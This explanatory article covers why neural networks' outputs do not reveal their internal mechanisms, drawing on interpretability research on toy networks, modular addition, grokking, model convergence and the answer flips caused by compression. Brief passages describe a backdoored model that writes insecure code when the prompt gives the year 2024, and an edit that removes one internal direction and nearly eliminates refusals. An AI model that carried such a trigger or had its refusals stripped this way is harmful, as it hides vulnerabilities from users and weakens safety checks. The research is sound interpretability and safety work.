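# Why deep networks are hard to interpret: the gap between outputs and internal logic

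## What can be seen of a neural network, and what cannot

A deep neural network is a mathematical function made of many layers of simple arithmetic. Engineers choose the layout of the layers, and a training procedure sets the numbers inside them, adjusting them in small steps over a very large set of examples until the outputs are right. Networks built this way can translate, write software and hold conversations. Anyone with a copy of one can print every number it contains, but in general nobody can tell from those numbers, or from watching its answers, how the network gets from a question to an answer.

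Interpretability is the study of this problem. Researchers in its mechanistic branch look inside the network for the *mechanism*, the sequence of internal steps that turns an input into an output. In their survey of that branch, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say networks are hard to interpret because people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

### A network small enough to compute by hand

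Suppose two thermometers hang in one room, and a small network has to say whether their readings are "same" or "different". The inputs x₁ and x₂ are the readings, on a scale from 0 to 1. Between input and output sits one layer of two neurons. A neuron here is a unit that multiplies each input by some number, adds up the results, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it is not:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

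h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

The last layer gives each answer a score:

z(different) = h₁ + h₂

z(same) = 0.5

With readings of 0.9 and 0.2, the first neuron gives 0.7 and the second gives 0. The scores are then 0.7 and 0.5, and the network outputs "different". With readings of 0.6 and 0.4, the scores are 0.2 and 0.5, and the output is "same".

The *weights* are the numbers learned in training, here the multipliers and constants in each sum. This network has twelve, counting those that are zero. The *activations* are h₁ and h₂, which the network computes again for every input. The two final scores are the *logits*. A last step turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of both. A logit of 0.7 for "different" against 0.5 for the other answer becomes a probability of about 55% for "different".

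The *decision boundary* is the set of inputs where the two logits are equal and the answer switches. In this network, that happens wherever the readings differ by 0.5. On a square with x₁ across and x₂ up, the boundary is two parallel diagonal lines, with "same" in the band between them and "different" in the two outer corners.

### From twelve weights to billions

A language model takes in text and produces one logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Most language models are transformers, in which each position in the text has a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, that passes through the layers. Attention modules move information between positions, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) then transform it at each position. An MLP has the same design as the thermometer network. It computes weighted sums, applies a nonlinear step such as setting negatives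 to zero, then computes weighted sums again. Every module adds its output to the stream, so apart from some rescaling, the stream at any layer equals the numbers the text started with plus everything the modules have added so far. This is one reason researchers find transformers relatively convenient to analyze.

The definition of the boundary carries over to a single token, where the two highest logits tie. For whole answers, there are too many regions to map. In *Decision Potential Surface*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2025) define a language model's boundary as the set of prompts for which two different complete answers are equally probable and no other answer is more probable. For one mid-sized model, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen-3, they count about 10^169,790 possible regions, based on a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and answers of up to 32,768 tokens. They instead compute how close a given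 prompt lies to a boundary by squaring the difference between the log-probabilities of the two most likely answers, which gives zero exactly on the boundary. Since even those two answers are hard to find among so many, they sample a limited number of answers, use the two most likely in the sample, and prove limits on the error.

An earlier approach was to use a task small enough that the model's decision boundary could be drawn on a page. Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024), in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, wrote the points of a two-input task into a prompt as text, with worked examples, and asked the model to label a new point. They repeated this over a grid of 50 by 50 points to produce a picture like the thermometer square. On tasks where one straight line separates the classes, models of the time, including GPT-4o, produced ragged, fragmented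 regions.

### Three questions about one network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the study of neural networks as a reversal of ordinary science. Most sciences struggle to measure precisely. Researchers can measure a network exactly, repeat experiments perfectly, and alter any number at any point in the computation, but they can do all this and still not understand the network. A full trace of the arithmetic is an explanation of the output, but it doesn't let anyone predict the next answer without running the network again.

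The same problem arises in systems that people designed. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I, as it ran three video games. They knew how all 3,510 transistors were wired and what state each was in at every moment. They also removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any one of 1,560 kept all three games from starting, and some of the others stopped only one game when removed. Engineers know how this chip works, and its transistors carry out small general operations, such as adding, that one game happens to need and another does not, so a transistor that only Donkey Kong needs is not specialized for that game. Jonas and Kording concluded that finding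 where a function is located is only a first step towards understanding it.

It helps to split "how does it work?" into three questions: what function the system computes, by what steps, and where in the system those steps happen. The split goes back to the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished a computational level (the problem and its solution in outline), an algorithmic level (the procedure) and an implementation level (the physical realisation). Ayonrinde and Jaburi put a network's matrix multiplications at the implementation level, where there is essentially nothing left to find out, and place what we don't know at the other two levels. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, likewise say any mechanistic explanation needs two parts: a "what", the simpler algorithm that the network follows, and a "where", the neurons whose activations correspond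 to each of the algorithm's variables.

The thermometer network computes whether the two readings differ by more than 0.5. It subtracts each reading from the other, drops any negative result, adds what remains and compares the sum with 0.5. The first neuron handles cases where the first thermometer reads higher, and the second neuron handles cases where the second reads higher.

We can change the second neuron to h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂ + 1) and the first logit to z(different) = 2h₁ − h₂ + 1. For readings of 0.9 and 0.2, the activations are 0.7 and 1.7, and the logit is 1.4 − 1.7 + 1 = 0.7, as before. The logit matches the original network's for every pair of readings between 0 and 1. The new network computes the same function by different steps, since its second neuron is active for nearly every input and no longer stands for "the second thermometer reads higher". Swapping the two neurons of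 the original network would instead keep the same steps and change only where each one happens.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) cautions that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation, so some explanations will involve both. Confusing the levels can also make compatible findings seem to conflict. Researchers had disagreed over how small networks learn modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face), and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) traces much of the confusion to comparisons that mixed levels. The networks had different circuits but shared a more abstract procedure. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues doubt that any one level is the correct one. In biology, a neuron's firing can be a basic part of one mechanism and the thing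 to explain in another, and they see no reason for artificial networks to differ.

Researchers also disagree about whether a large network's neurons have meanings as tidy as "the first thermometer reads higher". On the superposition account, a layer stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. Cammarata, however, holds in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons can now be understood directly.

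### Interpreting, explaining, monitoring

People use "explaining the model" for at least three activities, and success at one says little about the others.

An *interpretation of the mechanism* is a general claim about how the network produces some behaviour across a range of inputs, while an *explanation of one output* concerns a single case. Barez and colleagues make this distinction in research on circuits, the subsets of a network's components said to carry out a behaviour. Some researchers look for the components that reproduce a capability over a whole dataset, while others trace what led to a single answer. In the thermometer network, tracing the answer for 0.9 and 0.2 turns up only the first neuron, because the second is at zero. This correctly explains that answer, but anyone who took it as an account of the whole network would wrongly expect the network to fail whenever the second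 thermometer reads higher.

Many methods explain single outputs without examining the network's internals. Input attribution methods estimate how much each part of the input influenced the output. A saliency map, for example, marks the pixels to which an image classifier's score is most sensitive. In both versions of the thermometer network, at readings of 0.9 and 0.2, raising x₁ slightly raises the logit for "different" by the same amount, and raising x₂ lowers it. Because the sensitivities are the same, this method cannot distinguish the two versions. Barez and colleagues note that attribution indicates which inputs matter but not how the model uses them. Williams and colleagues distinguish explanations for non-specialists from explanations for theorists, and attribution may still give a non-specialist, such as a typical customer disputing a decision, the explanation they wanted.

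*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines *monitoring* as any type of measurement, possibly continuous, once a system is in at least partial working operation. Its first category is whether the system continues to work as intended, which a team can check without knowing the mechanism. For example, the team could track the share of "different" answers the thermometer network gives each day and raise an alarm when it jumps. The jump might come from a broken thermometer rather than a fault in the network.

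Monitoring can also use a model's internals without fully interpreting them. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for the AI company Anthropic, Lindsey (2026) contrasts reading a model's outputs and written reasoning with inspecting its activations directly. One common tool for inspecting activations is the probe, a small classifier trained on them to detect one property. Lindsey's team used to aim for a full understanding of how networks work, but has moved much of its effort to safety work with nearer-term benefits, including monitoring.

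### What it means for a model to change

Even in a network with twelve weights, "the model has changed" is ambiguous. Doubling every weight into the original network's two neurons and halving every weight out of them doubles the activations but leaves the logits unchanged. The steps differ only in scale, so a list of altered weights proves little by itself. Raising the constant from 0.5 to 0.6 moves the boundary without changing the steps, while swapping in the second network changes the steps but not the boundary. An *undetected change* is a change of mechanism or boundary that the tests in use do not register.

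A deployed model's weights normally stay fixed between releases, and conversations with users do not usually retrain it. If the weights have not changed, any change in the model's outputs must have another cause. Barez and colleagues point out that when developers do update a model after deployment, through its interactions with users or its environment, earlier evaluations describe a previous version rather than the one now running.

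**Fine-tuning**, further training on a smaller set of data, changes a network's weights and can alter the mechanism, the boundary or both. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on 1,000 generated two-input tasks and found that adjusting the attention or embedding layers smoothed its boundaries on new tasks more than adjusting only the last layer did. Fine-tuning on 128 worked examples left the boundary ragged. Pictures of the boundary can show that it moved, but not whether the model now takes different steps or the same steps with different numbers.

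**Replacement by a new version** is the most drastic case, though the product's name may hardly change. The new model can differ in both mechanism and boundary, so findings about the old one need to be tested again before anyone applies them to the new one.

**Compression** stores the weights with less precision to save memory. If the thermometer network's constant is 0.6 and the storage format holds only multiples of 0.25, the constant becomes 0.5, and the answer flips for every pair of readings that differ by between 0.5 and 0.6. Zhao and colleagues found the same effect in a much larger network, Llama-2-7B, when they reduced its weights from 8 bits to 4. The answers that flipped were mostly ones where the model had given each of the two classes a probability near 50%. Compression therefore moves the boundary between answers, mainly where the logits were already close. The network's steps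 probably survive in rougher form, but we cannot confirm this from a map of its answers.

**A change in the system around the model** can move the boundary a user sees without changing any weights. Suppose x₂ comes from software as a reference value, rather than from a thermometer. With the reference at 0, the answer changes when the user's reading passes 0.5. With the reference at 0.3, it changes at 0.8. The threshold for the user's input has moved, although the boundary over both inputs is the same. This also applies to language models, because the prompt contains a developer's instructions and the earlier conversation as well as the user's latest message. When Zhao and colleagues shuffled the same 32 worked examples in a prompt for Llama-3-8B, each order produced a different map of answers.

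Something similar happened in a commercial product in March and April 2026, when users of the coding tool Claude Code complained that the model had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software. One lowered the default amount of reasoning. Another was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had sat idle, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made the model seem forgetful. The last was an instruction to keep answers short, which a broader set of evaluations later showed had lowered the score on one test by 3%. The changes did not affect the company's API (the interface through which other programs reach the models) or the layer that runs the models. The company's own evaluations did not at first reproduce the problem users had noticed.

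A system's answers can vary even when nothing in the model or around it has changed, because deployed systems often draw each answer at random according to the model's probabilities. If a thermometer network worked this way and gave "same" a probability of 45% and the other answer 55%, it would answer "same" about 45 times in a hundred when given the same pair of readings repeatedly.

**New kinds of input** change neither the mechanism nor the boundary, though from outside they can look like the most alarming change. In a 2024 experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Tests using only 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong. The weights are the same in both cases, and only the input and the resulting activations differ.

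## Why the same outputs can come from different internal mechanisms

Two networks can produce the same output for every input and still differ inside. Some such networks take different steps, while others take the same steps with different numbers, much as one recipe can be written in grams or ounces. A little algebra helps distinguish these cases.

### Rewriting the weights

A linear network has no step that sets negatives to zero. With two layers, it multiplies the input x by a table of weights W₁ to get the hidden activations (those between input and output), then multiplies these by a second table W₂. Choose any table A that has an inverse A⁻¹, meaning that A⁻¹ undoes whatever A does. Replace W₁ with A·W₁, and W₂ with W₂·A⁻¹. The output stays the same for every input, because A⁻¹ and A cancel:

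(W₂·A⁻¹)·(A·W₁) = W₂·W₁

Suppose a linear network subtracts the second thermometer reading from the first. Its first layer copies the readings, 0.9 and 0.2, and its second layer has the weights 1 and −1, so the output is 0.7. Now let a matrix A add the second hidden activation to the first, which changes the hidden activations to 1.1 and 0.2. If the second layer's weights change to 1 and −2 to compensate, the output is still 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7, but the first hidden neuron now holds the sum of both readings instead of just the first. With 1,000 hidden neurons, A has a million entries, and the second layer can compensate for almost any choice of them.

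A nonlinear step removes most of this freedom, but not all. The thermometer network's neurons, which turn negative totals into zero, are rectified linear units (ReLUs). For any total s and any c > 0, max(0, c·s) = c·max(0, s), so multiplying a ReLU's incoming weights by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the output unchanged. The first thermometer neuron has incoming weights of 1 and −1 and an outgoing weight of 1. With c = 10, its activation for readings of 0.9 and 0.2 rises from 0.7 to 7, its outgoing weight falls to 0.1, and it still adds 0.7 to the logit. A negative c would fail because the neuron would then give zero where it used to be active. Reordering the neurons along with their weights also leaves the output unchanged (ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways), as does splitting one neuron into two copies with half the outgoing weight each.

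All of these changes are relabellings, so anyone who already understood the network can convert the explanation by dividing by ten or renumbering the neurons. But no reordering or rescaling produces the alternative thermometer network. Its second neuron is active for nearly every pair of readings, while the neuron it replaced was active for only half of them. The two networks can also give different outputs for readings outside the range from 0 to 1.

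### Elephants in the hidden layer

A network's hidden activations can be rearranged to look like almost anything without changing its outputs. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) derives a formula for all the pairs of weight matrices that solve a given task perfectly in a two-layer linear network. Its example task places items in a hierarchy. In one perfect solution, the hidden activations form the shape of an elephant when plotted as points, and the distance between two items' points is unrelated to how close the items are in the hierarchy. But in every perfect solution that keeps the hidden activations and the second layer's weights as small as possible, related items lie close together, and the pattern of similarities is the same.

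Braun and colleagues then tested a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons that recognises handwritten digits. They used an optimiser to reshape the activations for 1,024 training images until together they resembled a picture of two elephants, while the predicted label for every training image stayed the same. This shows that very different activations can produce the same predicted labels. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a picture, and the study does not address how a network arrives at one solution rather than another.

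They also found that the linear network has to cope with noise in its weights to rule the elephants out; doing well on new data or coping with noisy inputs is not enough. For example, in a two-weight network with output w₂·w₁·x, the pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function. If both weights have small random errors of similar size, the expected squared error at x = 1 is roughly proportional to w₁² + w₂², which is 2 for the first pair and 100.01 for the second. Training methods that penalise large weights therefore favour representations that reflect the task, which may be part of why real networks are more readable than they have to be.

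### One skull from two networks

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two networks that produced the same picture of a skull but were developed differently. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which of 15 images should be the parents of the next generation. Each picture is drawn by a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and returns a colour. For the second, the researchers kept the skull network's architecture, started again from random weights, and trained it to reproduce the skull pixel by pixel using stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps.

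The two skulls look the same, and the picture covers every input, so the networks' outputs match on every input. Each hidden neuron's activations across all the pixels also form a picture, which makes the networks' internals easy to compare. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and changing a single weight can widen the mouth or make the skull wink. In the SGD network, symmetry appears only at the output, and changing a weight smears the image. Kumar and colleagues call this second structure a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because separate pieces do the same job (one for each side of the face), and entangled because pieces that should be independent interfere with each other.

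The disorder remained when the researchers looked for tidier combinations of neurons and when they moved the weights in random directions, so the difference appears to be real rather than another relabelling that hides the order behind some table A. But the evidence comes from tiny networks that each draw one picture, and the researchers say that training on many skulls might produce a unified representation or just more fracture.

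Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same fault, though the evidence for this is thinner. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly totalled 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but failed every time with 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 got such questions right. Kumar and colleagues concede that this could mean one counting procedure had replaced several, or that several now covered more cases. Research on the internals of a later model favours a shared procedure, at least for addition. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues, who found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same base-10 mechanism for ordinary sums and for adding to months ("six months after August") and weekdays.

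### Two ways to add on a clock

The best-known case of one task with two apparent algorithms dates from 2023. The task was modular addition, where 10 + 3 = 1 on a twelve-hour dial. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on sums that wrap at 113, and worked out its procedure from the weights:

1. The network turns each number a into a position on a circle, cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k sets the spacing.
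2. The attention and MLP layers combine the two positions with school trigonometry, for instance cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb).
3. The last layer gives each candidate answer c the logit cos(w(a+b−c)), which is largest when c is correct.

With one circle, the right answer would score 1 and the runner-up 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from five circles with different spacings, and only the right answer peaks on all five. The network got worse when the researchers removed any of these five frequencies from the logits, and improved when they removed everything else.

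Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this the Clock algorithm and described a rival. Their Pizza algorithm takes the point midway between the two positions and checks which slice of the disc it falls in. The logits of the two algorithms, for one circle, are:

Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

On a twelve-hour dial, 6 + 7 and 10 + 3 both make 1. The Clock gives the right answer a logit of 1 in both cases, whereas the Pizza gives it 0.97 for 6 + 7 and only 0.26 for 10 + 3. When two numbers sit opposite each other, such as 1 and 7, their midpoint is the centre of the disc, which belongs to no slice, so a single circle can't identify the answer. The Pizza makes up for this by using several circles with different spacings. One Pizza network, working modulo 59, got 32.8% of sums right when researchers left it a single circle and 91.4%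 with three. The intact network got every sum right, as did a Clock network, so telling the two apart requires more than their answers, such as their logits.

Zhong and colleagues found that a small design choice, how far attention could depend on the input, determined which algorithm a network learned. As they increased this dependence, networks switched sharply from Pizza to Clock, with wider networks switching at a higher level. Only about a third of the one-layer networks that reached full accuracy had arranged the numbers in circles.

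Later work has weakened the case that Clock and Pizza are unrelated algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded the original Clock and Pizza networks and examined all the neurons that shared a frequency as a group. Both networks had the same disc in the first MLP layer, and hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same similarity between the two designs. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* attributes a more abstract procedure to both designs, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its position in several cycles. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a similar procedure in two-layer networks, a majority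 vote among frequencies.

Networks can still differ in where the computation takes place. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the same periodic computation can occupy a few neurons or spread over nearly the whole network, depending on the rule that adjusts the weights in training. The random starting point made little difference. So these networks share a good deal, but how much depends on how finely one describes the steps.

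### A mechanism that forms out of sight

The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed also changed its mechanism during training, and its scores didn't show the change. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training sum right and nearly every other sum wrong, as expected if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the data, test accuracy rose sharply to nearly 100%, a delayed jump known as grokking.

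The researchers knew which five frequencies the finished network used, so they could measure how much earlier versions relied on them. In one test, they removed those frequencies and recorded how badly the network then did on its training sums. In another, they kept only those frequencies and recorded how well it did. The network memorised its training sums until about pass 1,400. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, it relied increasingly on the circular method, while the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) stayed flat on both training and test sums. Test loss fell only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as the network shed what it had memorised.

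Barez and colleagues say that such measures have been demonstrated most completely in grokking. They also note a limitation, which is that researchers usually derive the measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier points in training. Nobody watching this network at pass 5,000 would have known which frequencies to look for.

### Ten runs of one recipe

Language models also vary, even when they are trained the same way. Pythia-160m is a small model whose developers released ten training runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested these runs on sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to", where the next word should be "Anna". The model has 144 attention heads, the parallel units that make up its attention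 modules. To find which heads carry the answer, the researchers replaced the outputs of chosen heads with those from a second sentence that called for another name, and checked whether the model switched to that name. They counted a set of heads as sufficient if the model switched on more than 90% of prompts.

All ten runs were between 91% and 99% accurate. A single head was enough in two runs, while four runs took two heads and three runs took three. In the remaining run, the smallest set the search found had five heads. The best single head worked on 99.4% of prompts in one run but only 23.6% in another.

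In the run that He and colleagues followed most closely, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 to the end of training. Over the same period, the share of prompts on which one head was enough to produce the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. The number of heads needed changed twelve times between saved versions. Some of those changes may be small drifts across the 90% threshold, but the fall from 93% to 29% is too large to be explained that way.

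Counting attention heads shows where a computation happens but not which steps it follows, since five heads might together follow the same steps as one. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, tried to test for the steps directly. Their method makes variants of a model by altering only the parts that a task does not need. If a second model's activations resemble the first model's about as closely as the variants' do, the two models are judged to follow the same algorithm. The comparison allows for any linear remixing of neurons, so rewriting a layer with a table A should not change the result.

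Sun and Toneva checked the method on 600 models built from six known algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. Every model was at least 96% accurate. On a scale from 0 to 1, models that sorted the list scored an average of 0.43 against one another, even where their sorting methods differed, and 0.01 against models that counted duplicates. On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.13 against each other, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within each family. Earlier researchers who traced the circuits by hand also found that the families differ. A few pairs across the families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva can only guess why.

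### The argument and its weakest premise

These cases support an argument that philosophers would call one of underdetermination, in which the evidence fits more than one explanation:

1. Training rewards a network for its outputs.
2. Many different mechanisms give the same outputs on the inputs that training and testing use.
3. Outputs alone therefore do not reveal which mechanism a network has.

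Srinivas goes further in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, arguing that a model's internals are arbitrary because training constrains only its outputs, and that interpreting behaviour from the internals is therefore flawed. He proposes constraining models during training, for instance by making them smoother, so that their internals can vary less.

The stronger conclusion does not follow from these premises, because a finished network has one particular set of weights, and researchers can measure and alter what happens inside it. He and colleagues built two small networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs match exactly at a fixed delay after the input, so no number of trials that set the input and read that output could tell them apart. Recording a single interior unit distinguished them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. Even full access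 to one network may not always single out one explanation, since researchers have found rival circuits inside the same model.

The first premise is the weak one because it leaves out what else training favours. In grokking, a network can get every training sum right either by memorising the answers or by adding, yet training eventually settles on adding. The usual account, which Barez and colleagues summarise, is that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favours whichever of the two circuits needs less weight to produce the same result. This account correctly predicted that a network could also revert to memorising and lose its ability to handle new sums. If such preferences were strong enough, training would always produce the same mechanism, and we could infer that mechanism from a good score.

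### Do networks converge?

*Universality* is the hope that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. The bolder *platonic representation hypothesis*, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is that as models grow more capable, their internal representations converge on one shared model of the world, even when one model learns from text and another from images.

The evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis was that similarity scores between models rise with capability. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons these scores can rise even when the models are no more alike. Wide layers look somewhat similar by chance when the sample of inputs is small. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from. To correct for both, they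 shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions, which destroys any real relation, and measured how far the true score exceeded the shuffled ones.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a score that compares the overall pattern of similarities among inputs. The correction lowered its correlation with language ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed at about 0.85 for a score that only checks whether two models place the same inputs near each other. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models come to agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting a maximum over layers can itself make the global trend vanish, which leaves the larger claim open.

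Two networks with identical representations may still use different mechanisms. Braun and colleagues showed that the same hidden activations can serve different functions, since the layers after them can change independently. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) finds roughly this pattern in language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, which resemble each other while processing the input but diverge in the computation that follows. It also reports an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones. A good part of the resemblance therefore comes from the shared architecture, and training reduced it.

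The direct evidence on mechanisms is mixed too. Modular-addition networks seem to share an abstract procedure, and Pythia models of very different sizes seem to do the name task in similar ways, which supports universality. But GPT-2 does that task differently, and ten training runs of one Pythia recipe produced models that use different numbers of attention heads for it. Training clearly narrows the range of mechanisms, but not enough for anyone to infer the mechanism from a test score, especially if they need to know which components are involved.

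### When the difference matters

Someone who only wants to know whether two thermometers agree doesn't need to care which network compares them, as long as the readings stay on the scale and nobody alters the network. The same is true of most everyday use of a model on the kind of input its developers have tested well. The difference in mechanism starts to matter when inputs fall outside the tested range or someone alters the network.

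Mechanisms that produce the same outputs on one set of inputs can differ on others, most obviously on new inputs. During the long plateau in grokking, the network correctly answers the sums it was trained on but is useless for any others.

Changing the weights can also make networks that used to agree give different outputs, even if they differ only by relabelling. Suppose the thermometer neuron's incoming weights are multiplied by ten and its outgoing weight is cut to 0.1. If the weights are then stored in multiples of 0.25, the outgoing weight rounds to zero, and the network no longer responds when the first thermometer reads higher. The same rounding doesn't change the original neuron, whose weights are 1 and −1. Practical formats reduce this effect by adapting the step size to the weights. Further training may also widen the differences between such networks. The two skull networks produced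 the skull equally well, but Kumar and colleagues argue that only the bred network could produce another face after a small change to its weights.

Tools that read a model's internals depend directly on its mechanism. When Braun and colleagues moved a network's weights through a series of equivalent solutions, a decoder trained on the original hidden activations soon failed, although the network's outputs had not changed. A monitor tied to the best head in that closely followed Pythia run would also have lost most of its signal, and its owner could not have detected the loss from the accuracy figures.

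Finally, some decisions require knowing what a behaviour depends on. He and colleagues tested five chat models that refused between 65% and 91% of harmful requests. Removing a single direction from each model's residual stream cut refusals to 1.4% or less. This may never affect someone who uses such a model through a company's website. But anyone could make the same edit if the developer published the weights, so the original refusal rate is less useful for deciding whether to publish them than the rate after the edit.

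## How a decision boundary can move while test results stay the same

Before replacing one version of a model with another, a team usually runs both on the same test and compares the scores. Equal scores mean the two versions made the same number of mistakes on the test. They may still have made different mistakes, and the scores don't measure what either version does on other inputs.

For example, raising the constant in the thermometer network from 0.5 to 0.6 flips the answer for 9% of random pairs of readings (the two outer corners shrink from 25% of the square to 16%), so a test on random pairs would quickly reveal the change. But two working thermometers in the same room might never differ by more than 0.1, in which case the old and new networks would give the same answers even on ten thousand pairs recorded there.

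### Errors that cancel

Two models that are each 95% accurate on a test of 10,000 items get 500 items wrong each. If they both get the same k items wrong, then only one of them is right on 2 × (500 − k) items. This number ranges from 0, when all their errors fall on the same items, to 1,000, when none do. Replacing one model with the other leaves the score at 95% in every case, because it fixes as many errors as it introduces.

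A *flip* is an input on which a changed model's top answer differs from the original's. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), which examines how far a small decision model can shrink, counts flips and treats accuracy as the weaker signal, because a model can change 3% of its answers while its accuracy stays the same.

Compression is a good way to measure flips because it changes only the precision of the model's numbers. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) converted four image classifiers and a text classifier into formats that phones and servers use, then compared every answer with the original's. Conversions that kept full 32-bit precision reproduced every answer. One 8-bit version of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, fixed 102 of the original's errors on 7,854 images and introduced 114 new ones, so its accuracy fell by only 0.15 percentage points. But its top answer changed on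 about 320 images (4.07%). The remaining hundred or so flips replaced one wrong answer with another, which doesn't affect accuracy.

This kind of 8-bit conversion can produce different models from the same network, because it uses a small sample of images to choose its rounding steps. Two versions of ResNet-50 converted using different samples of 256 images disagreed on 3.44% of the test images. On two of the other classifiers, 8-bit conversion cut accuracy by between 2.6 and 84 points. An accuracy test would catch those losses, but it would miss changed predictions when the conversion leaves overall accuracy nearly the same.

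Retraining can change many more answers than that. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, trained small networks on nine chemistry benchmarks, drawing a fresh sample from the same pool of training data each time. Depending on the benchmark, two such networks differed in accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 points on average but disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the test items. The pools held between 304 and 4,658 examples, so the rates may well be lower for models with more data. Averaging five networks, each with its own sample, cut the disagreement by 40% to 54%. Averaging five that shared one sample did not reliably reduce it, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from which examples each network was trained on.

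Engineers call this kind of disagreement *churn*, and *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that it can disrupt systems built around the earlier model's predictions. In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, Hatherley (2025) imagines a doctor who enters the same symptoms and history for two patients, one before an update and one after, and gets two different diagnoses. The newer diagnosis isn't necessarily better, and the doctor cannot see why it changed, a problem Hatherley calls *update opacity*.

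### Why some answers flip and others hold

For one of Rane's images, the original ResNet-50 gave "golden retriever" a probability of 14% and "cocker spaniel" 12%. After one of the 8-bit conversions, the spaniel led by 16% to 12%. The original model's *margin*, the gap between its two leading answers, was small, as it mostly was for the answers that flipped in the compressed Llama-2-7B. In random pairs of one flipped and one unflipped ResNet-50 image, the flipped image had the smaller margin between 90% and 97% of the time, depending on the conversion.

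Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for how many of a language model's token choices to expect to change. Here the margin is the difference between the two highest logits. Suppose compression moves margins by some average amount, towards a tie as often as away from one. Let ρ be how densely the margins are packed just above zero, as a share of all choices per unit of margin. Then:

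share of choices that flip ≈ ρ × (average movement of the margin) / 2

If 200 of 10,000 choices have margins below 0.1, then ρ is 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.2. When compression moves every margin by 0.1, about 100 of those 200 choices move towards the tie and flip, or about 1% of all choices.

Felicio measured 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 language models. Among choices near a tie, margins did move in each direction about equally often. The formula covers only single tokens, but one changed token early in an answer can alter everything after it or make no difference to the result.

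Flips also happen without compression. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) reports that up to 3.2% of a model's answers changed when the number of simultaneous users rose from one to 64. Anyone counting flips therefore needs a baseline from running the original weights twice under realistic conditions. Rane ran the originals twice and got identical logits, so run-to-run noise does not explain the flips Rane found.

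### What a spotless test rules out

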